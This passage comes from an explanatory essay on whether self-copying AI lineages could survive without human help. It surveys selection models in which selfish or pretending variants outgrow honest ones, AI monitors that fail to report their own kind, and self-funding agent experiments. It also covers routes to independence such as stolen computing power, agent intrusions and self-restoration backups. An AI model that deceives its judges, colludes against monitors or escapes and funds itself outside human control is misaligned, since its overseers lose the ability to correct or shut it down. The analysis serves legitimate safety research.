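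This part of the model is hard to take literally because it treats careful judgement as an inherited trait that spreads when its carriers have more children, whereas companies and governments can change how they choose AI systems within a year. Customers who choose well also often get a better product. But the problem is real for harms that fall on other people, since a customer has little reason to pay for checks that mainly protect strangers.

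Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar conclusion from a model of bargaining. Suppose an AI population would lose 30 per cent of its output without people. If it doesn't care about people, it would give up at most 30 per cent to keep their cooperation. If people need 20 per cent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, a deal that benefits both sides is possible, but it stops being possible if better robots cut the AI population's loss to 10 per cent.

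Making AI more capable doesn't change this calculation unless it also changes how much AI depends on people. An AI population that produces 1,000 times as much also has 1,000 times as much to lose by giving resources away. However, people may need a smaller share if AI makes them more productive.

Mohseni also shows that "people" may be too broad a category. If AI could buy the labour or materials it needs from any of several identical groups, those groups would undercut one another until none gained much. A small group that controlled all the advanced chips could do very well, but its bargaining power would not automatically help anyone else.

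In another version, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose that well-behaved variants leave 20 per cent of resources to people, while a selfish variant leaves nothing. The selfish variant will spread unless sanctions, such as customers leaving or developers retiring it, take at least 20 per cent of its resources on average. If monitors catch half of the selfish variants, sanctions must take at least 40 per cent of the resources of those caught.

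Selfish variants are harder to eliminate if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because selfish monitors don't report them. Suppose honest monitors catch half of the offenders and take half of their resources, for an expected loss of 25 per cent. Selfish variants then die out if they start as less than a fifth of the population, but take over if they start as more. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population.

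### Growing without human help

Lo and Zhao have a separate test for whether a lineage can grow without human help. A self-directed lineage that gets none multiplies by m in a normal cycle and by h_A after a shock. Its long-run growth rate is

γ_A = p log h_A + (1 − p) log m

using natural logarithms. The lineage grows if γ_A is above zero and shrinks if it is below. The logarithms are there because growth compounds, so one very bad cycle can undo many good ones.

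When p = 0.05 and m = 1.5, if the lineage can restore half of its copies after a shock (h_A = 0.5), γ_A is 0.35 and the lineage grows by about 42 per cent a cycle. If it can restore only 3 copies in 10,000, γ_A is −0.020 and it shrinks by about 2 per cent a cycle.

The break-even point is about one copy in 2,200, because there are on average 19 normal cycles for every shock, and growing by half in each one multiplies the population about 2,200 times. A real lineage would need a better recovery rate, because Lo and Zhao treat the population as large enough for chance to average out. At a rate of one in 2,200, a lineage of 1,000 copies would often keep none.

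A positive γ_A doesn't show that a lineage can persist without being useful. The growth m comes from the resources that copies earn, and Lo and Zhao include revenue and attention among those resources. A "self-directed" AI system could therefore be a popular product whose earnings all go into making more copies of it. It would have a functional niche, and its customers could end its growth by leaving.

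Suppose that customers account for 0.6 of the 1.5 copies that each copy leaves in a normal cycle. If the customers leave, m falls from 1.5 to 0.9. Even if the lineage can still restore half of its copies after a shock, γ_A drops from 0.35 to about −0.13, and the lineage shrinks by about 13 per cent a cycle. Testing whether it could persist without users would require measuring m without any money or equipment that people chose to provide.

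In Lo and Zhao's model, "service" means something a copy does for people at the expense of its own copying, which is narrower than usefulness. A programming assistant that earned more than it cost to run would be useful without sacrificing any copying. Their finding that selection eliminates service therefore doesn't imply that it eliminates useful products.

#### Two ways to lose the need for help

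A lineage could also spend resources on improving its ability to restore itself, perhaps by keeping backups on computers it controls. Lo and Zhao compare this with service as two ways of securing restoration. Each unit of resources spent on service brings r × h_H/c units of restoration from people. If a unit spent on self-restoration brings more than that, selection favours spending everything on self-restoration instead of service.

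Service to people stops abruptly at a threshold, which is 9 units of restoration when p = 0.05, c = 0.10, h_H = 1 and accuracy is 95 per cent. Just below the threshold, about 45 per cent of copies serve people, using about 4.5 per cent of the lineage's resources. Just above it, the lineage uses that share for its own recovery, and people get nothing. A gradual improvement in backup technology could therefore end service quite suddenly, although a real population would take many cycles to adjust.

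Service can also disappear without any new technology, because the AI population grows. If people can restore at most a million copies in total after a shock, each copy can expect less help as the number of copies rises. With p = 0.05, c = 0.10, 98 per cent accuracy and h_A = 0.5, selection stops favouring service once the population reaches about 970,000. If m is 1.5, the lineage can keep growing without human help, so service eventually disappears permanently.

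If h_A is only 0.0003, the corresponding population is about 1.6 billion. A long run without shocks could take the lineage past that point, but because γ_A is negative, it can't grow forever without help. In Lo and Zhao's simulation, shocks repeatedly cut the population back, and service returned each time.

This kind of dilution happens only if help is scarce, as spare computers and engineers' time are. But a software patch can fix a billion copies about as easily as a thousand. Lo and Zhao assume help works like this in another part of the paper, where population growth doesn't reduce the help available to each copy.

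There, they also find that complete dependence gives people some protection even when AI does too little for them. If a lineage that can't restore itself harms people so much that their numbers fall, fewer people are left to restore it. The next shocks shrink the AI population, and people can begin to recover. In the model, this prevents AI from driving the human population to zero, but it would allow repeated declines.

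### Systems that design their successors

Most of these models have fixed types that become more or less common. But AI systems increasingly help to design later ones, and a successor may have little in common with the system that designed it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, represents possible programs as a tree that branches forever, so development never returns to an earlier program. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and Harris calls that amount the program's fitness.

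A program's immediate fitness poorly predicts how many descendants it will have later. Suppose that program A gets enough computing power for two successors, but each of its descendants gets enough for only half a successor on average. Program B and each of its descendants get enough for an average of 1.1. After one generation A is ahead, but after ten, A has an average of about 0.004 descendants and B has about 2.6.

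Harris therefore uses a "lineage exponent", the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run. It is 0.5 for A and 1.1 for B. A very popular AI system's lineage can die out if the system designs poor successors, and Harris shows that average fitness could fall towards zero if all the available designs led to less fit successors.

He also finds conditions that prevent this. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have a chance, above some fixed minimum, of producing a "locked" copy, which makes only exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve good designs while other descendants try new ones. Average fitness then approaches the highest level that any design can reach. Whether this is good for people depends on what programs had to do to get computing power.

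Harris's result that real usefulness and deception will both evolve if both add to fitness depends on these conditions and on the two evolving independently. Under these assumptions, both approach their highest possible levels, because even a very useful system gets more computing power if it also deceives its judges.

Harris's result assumes that a system's usefulness and its ability to deceive people are independent. If a system had to become less useful to deceive people better, the winning design might deceive little. The same could be true if people cut off systems they caught deceiving them. But where deception doesn't make a system less useful and nobody notices it, the result is hard to avoid.

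*Evolving Deception* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents competed in bidding and revised their own strategies. When only winning counted, the agents became more deceptive. Agents that the researchers steered towards honesty improved less reliably in unfamiliar kinds of competition.

Punishing self-directed AI systems more harshly can favour systems that only pretend to serve people. Lo and Zhao consider a case without shocks in which people reduce the copying of systems they judge to be self-directed, but get one judgement in ten wrong. Real service lowers a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to serve lowers it by 15 per cent, and escaping human control lowers it by 20 per cent. Honest systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. With a lower penalty, systems grow faster by remaining self-directed, even though people catch and punish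 them nine times in ten. Pretenders overtake honest systems when the penalty is higher, because the honest ones lose too much growth to mistaken punishment. With a penalty of 90 per cent, for example, honest systems keep about 82 per cent of their growth, while pretenders keep 85 per cent.

Honest systems would outcompete deceptive ones under a wider range of conditions if people judged systems more accurately. Making pretence harder, perhaps with tests that are difficult to pass without doing the work, would have the same effect.

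Harris assumes that people control all the computing power, so a useless program can last in his model only while people mistakenly or carelessly keep running it. He leaves out systems that can communicate with one another, change their plans in response to what people do, or get computing power without a person deciding to provide it.

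## Could self-copying AI programs pay their own way?

Copying an AI model's file is cheap and exact, unlike training a new model, but the file does nothing until a computer runs it. Somebody has to provide that computer and its electricity for as long as the copy runs.

### What a copy costs to run

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each. A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second can copy the file in about 13 minutes. Running the copy takes a server with enough specialised chips to hold the whole model in memory. If such a server rents for $20 an hour, a year costs about $175,000. These figures are rough. Many customers normally share the cost of a server, but a runaway copy with no customers would have to pay all of it.

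Smaller and more efficient models cost much less to run. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites one that, according to its maker, costs about a dollar an hour, or $8,760 a year. An agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks) can also buy answers from an AI company instead of running a model itself. To copy itself, it then has to copy only its instructions, memory and the keys to its accounts, but the company can refuse to serve it.

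Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when

expected income ≥ model + tools + servers + payment fees + failed attempts

with everything measured over the same period. Breaking even keeps one copy going, and only a surplus pays for more. If an agent earns $1,000 a month and costs $700 to run, it has $300 left. If setting up a copy with some money in reserve costs $900, the agent can afford one every three months. A 30 per cent fall in its prices would end the copying, and the copies themselves could cause that fall, since they all sell the same work.

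Copying can also bankrupt a lineage. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) wrote programs that rent their own servers, and tested them with simulated money in a simulated market. The programs are not AI models. Each one pays €98 a month for its server, shares freely licensed videos, and rents a server for a new copy when it has enough Bitcoin. Starting with €10,000 and no income, the first program grew to a fleet of 33 within 25 days, and all 33 had shut down by day 153. The same money would have paid for a single server for more than eight years.

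In a second simulation, the programs received a made-up income set at ten times their rent, partly because the test network lost about half of the payments. The fleet stayed between about 40 and 80 programs for most of the 510 days, growing while money came in and shrinking when the payments paused. No customer paid for anything in either simulation, so the results show that the programs can manage money but not that anyone would pay them.

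The copies also varied in caution, meaning how much money they kept in reserve before copying themselves. The less cautious ones made copies about 50 per cent faster while they had income, and the cautious ones did no better when income paused. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution. This is less certain because the most cautious group was still slightly larger than the least cautious one on day 450.

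### Where support could come from

| Source of support | Who provides it | Can they refuse? | Kind of niche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Customers | Yes | Functional |
| Donations, attention and speculation | Fans and investors | Yes | Functional, even if the program does no useful work |
| Fraud | Victims | Not until they find out | Ecological only |
| Stolen computing power | Owners of the computers | Not until they notice | Ecological only |
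| Trade with other machines | Other programs | Usually | Functional for each seller, but perhaps not for the whole group |

A program that supported itself through legitimate work would not need an owner, but it would still need customers. Their payments belong under *u*, as in Miller and Drexler's direct market. Such a program would therefore fit the view that machines last only while someone wants them.

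A self-copying AI program might have one advantage over an ordinary business, since no owner would take a profit. But AI companies sell the same sort of work and can offer contracts and refunds. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and reportedly earned about $200 in a week. At a dollar an hour, running an agent all week costs $168, which would leave about $32.

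Donations can keep a program going for years. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey started as performance art, attracted $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. At a dollar an hour, that would cover one agent's costs for more than five years, even if nobody took further interest in it. An endowment of about $219,000, earning 4 per cent interest, would cover them for as long as borrowers kept paying, though a second copy would need a second endowment.

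Small voluntary payments are harder to rely on, because people often don't contribute to a service they can get without contributing. Dogariu and Pouwelse cite a study of the file-sharing network Gnutella in 2000, in which Eytan Adar and Bernardo Huberman found that 70 per cent of users shared no files.

Fraud and theft are different because the victims have not agreed to support the program. A program that lived on stolen computing power would be like a worm, and its copying would fall under *s*. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent told only to maximise its income may find that crime earns more than honest work. Training it to respect the law would reduce that risk but not remove it. Crime also gives victims, banks and the police a reason to shut the program down, which raises *d*.

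Stealing computing power is harder for a large AI model than for a worm. A worm fits on almost any computer and uses so little computing power that the owner may not notice for years. Hintze expects that a current large model spreading secretly would be easy to detect because it takes so much computation to run, though he says better hardware and algorithms may change this. Small models therefore deserve the most attention, especially as they become more capable.

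AI agents can break into other people's systems. Lo and Zhao report that during a test at OpenAI in 2026, about 700 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But OpenAI was still paying for the agents' computing, so the incident is stronger evidence that agents can break into a system than that they could keep themselves running on it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried to measure the abilities needed for self-copying in RepliBench (2025). Its tasks covered getting money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of a company's systems, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running. The best models of early 2025 could do many of these things separately, including renting servers, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that ran reliably for long periods.

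Newer break-in experiments cited by Müller and colleagues show that those results are now a poor guide to what models can do. But RepliBench mostly measured whether a model could carry out the steps. A lineage also needs enough income or stolen computing power to replace the copies it loses, and this depends on customers, victims and competitors as much as on the model.

### Agents that had to earn their keep

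A few experimenters have released programs meant to support themselves. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an early attempt to make an agent that "lives for itself, not as a tool for humans". The agent ran in 2022 on a test network, where the currency has no real value.

Spore.fun, which began in December 2024, used real money. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team, who run a computing service, created an AI agent that issued its own "meme coin", a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble. The agent promoted the coin on the social network X and paid for its computing with the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring that had slightly altered settings and issued their own coins. An agent that didn't reach the target within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to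 delete itself.

The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that the next three generations had six, four and one members. The average number of offspring per agent therefore rose from two to three, then fell to 0.67, 0.25 and zero. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was alive. It had about $114,000 in its wallet, probably enough to run a cheap agent for years.

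The money came from people who bought the coins. Many presumably hoped to sell them at a profit, so the agents had a functional niche in the broad sense, as a lottery does. Hu and Rong found that sudden enthusiasm could matter more to an agent's early prospects than anything in its code. Fewer new agents appeared as the enthusiasm faded.

People also did much to keep the lineage going. Automated traders called snipers bought up new coins as soon as agents issued them, leaving little for ordinary buyers, and wiped out one early generation. The developers wrote a patch, which annoyed legitimate buyers, and then a better one. They also had a switch that could shut down any agent, and X could suspend the agents' accounts. Spore.fun showed that software can collect money and use it to make copies, but the lineage it produced still depended on its developers.

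A later experiment, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents could earn money in other ways. The researchers gave six agents memory, internet access and a budget, and treated running out of money as death. They removed a standing instruction against pursuing self-preservation and assigned the agents no particular work. The agents wrote essays, composed music and made websites, but none earned enough to support itself before a starting balance of $600 ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day.

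On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by one of the agents. This was the first income any of them had earned outside a task set by the researchers, and it covered a third of one day's allowance. The agents had trouble with phone verification and other checks designed for people, much as models had in RepliBench. The researchers created accounts and repaired failures for them.

Masumori and colleagues also noticed that a model good at solving assigned problems was much worse at finding problems whose solutions would help it survive. Finding such problems may be a bigger obstacle than solving them. Qu and colleagues note that AI agents have written a 100,000-line compiler with little supervision, which is worth far more than a few days of computing, but someone had chosen that job for them. OpenLife is a small experiment with models that are no longer the strongest, and its six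 agents were not trying to copy themselves, so a better agent might well do what they could not.

Who owns the computers also matters. The software for the Conway automaton, another 2026 project, comes with a definition of an automaton that includes "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Its creator, Sigil, later announced having bought more servers for Conway Cloud. Even if the agents paid rent, a person had paid for the machines and could decide whether to buy more.

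An AI program could try to support itself by financial trading, which requires someone on the other side of the deal but no customers. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined ten projects that offer AI agents for investing in cryptocurrency. Only three traded with pooled money, and others gave advice or simulated trades. Their funds came from sources such as users' wallets, token sales and the projects' own money. An agent could in principle trade with its own savings instead, but it would have to keep beating other traders, many of whom also use software.

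As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no agent that fully supported itself financially. They found that most partial examples depended on a single source of income, usually a meme coin. They expect this to change as running costs fall, and point out that an agent needs to be profitable at only a few tasks. That is plausible, but so far the agents have mostly relied on speculative investment or researchers' money.

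### Machines that buy from machines

A self-funding program's customers need not be human. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. To save money, it replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an AI. An automated investment fund buys the company. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, instead of into family cars.

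Every company in this economy has a customer for its products, so each has a functional niche. But the economy as a whole produces nothing for people. It would be like a single large replicator, with mines, factories and banks as its organs, and would need only an ecological niche.

Alexander gives a simpler example with two companies. One makes mining robots out of steel, and the other uses mining robots to make steel. They could trade with each other indefinitely, and expand, without anyone else wanting robots or steel.

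As an invented example of this loop, suppose that a robot mines enough ore for ten tonnes of steel before it wears out, and that a new robot takes two tonnes. Each robot could then provide the steel for five more. But if each robot also needs $1,000 worth of chips, which neither company can make, and steel sells for $500 a tonne, the companies have to sell two tonnes of steel to outsiders for every new robot. They then depend on customers again, like Miller and Drexler's two useless rules.

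Alexander raises a strong objection to his own story. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so demand should always lead back to a person. Ownership should too, because people made the first investments. A rich person could pay for a pointless loop of companies, but it is hard to see why they would.

He thinks a loop could still form by accident. If there are a hundred companies between a mine and the final customer, and each supplies something slightly different from what the next one needs, the mine may end up doing something nobody wants. If each step preserved 99 per cent of the original purpose, only 37 per cent would remain after a hundred steps. But companies usually lose business when they supply the wrong thing, which corrects many of these errors.

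The economist Robert Murphy replied to Alexander in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016). He mainly argued that if people own the iron ore, robots cannot make trillions of copies of themselves without permission. This is a good answer to the steel loop if the owners can enforce their rights. A mine owner who no longer understands what the mine's AI managers are doing, or who cannot replace them, may have legal ownership without control.

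In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain how people might gradually lose power to AI. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. Institutions that keep people involved may fall behind, and people may find it harder to object because AI is also shaping politics and culture. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, through steps that can each look sensible to the people who take them.

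This weakens the argument from ownership more than the argument from demand. People could own shares in the whole economy and still want food, houses and holidays from it, but their wishes would count for little if they could not sell the shares, replace the managers or get help from the courts. In the bookkeeping used earlier, money that people can no longer withhold moves from *u* to *s*, even if their names are still on the accounts. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible path to that point but does not establish how likely people are to reach it.

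Some evidence suggests that AI agents would trade with one another. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), researchers gave agents limited resources and made them use energy to keep operating. The agents produced things, exchanged resources and sometimes supported one another, without being told to behave like traders. But the researchers had supplied the environment, including its opportunities for production.

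Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell how much trade between machines is real. The payment system x402 lets programs pay for data and computing automatically, and it has handled hundreds of millions of payments. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that this total does not measure adoption. An interested party can make payments to itself almost for free, and the public record does not show who controls the payments.

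Registrations are also a poor guide to how much business agents do. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 20,922 registered agents that advertised services to other software, but only 445 active wallets linked to them. Some wallets may serve several agents, and others may be missing from the records, but most of these agents were probably not doing much business. Having a wallet also doesn't make an agent independent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the people who run an agent's servers can still switch them off.

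### Chips, power and repair

Money is useful to a program only if somebody has computing power to sell. At present that depends on people who design and make chips, run power stations, lay cables and replace broken parts. A program can pay for this work without being able to do any of it, so a self-funding agent could have plenty of money and no material closure. Estimates of whether AI could grow without human help, including Lo and Zhao's γ_A, have to count this work as human help.

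*The Next Evolution* calls a general-purpose manufacturing machine that could gather all its own raw materials "a distant dream". Such a machine would also need energy, a way to repair itself and a way to clear away or recycle broken machines, which would otherwise eventually fill its surroundings.

No single machine has to do all this. Taylor and Dorin suggest that a factory of thousands or millions of different machines could achieve closure as a group. For AI, the group would have to include mines, chemical works, chip factories and a power grid, with robots to build and maintain them. People might automate most of these one at a time, for ordinary commercial reasons, without deciding to build a self-replicating system. But as with the lunar factory, even a small share of parts that only people could make would stop the copying.

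Existing computers would keep working for a while if people stopped making new ones. If a sixth of all servers failed each year and the power stayed on, half would be left after a little less than four years. Without people to run the power stations, most servers would stop much sooner.
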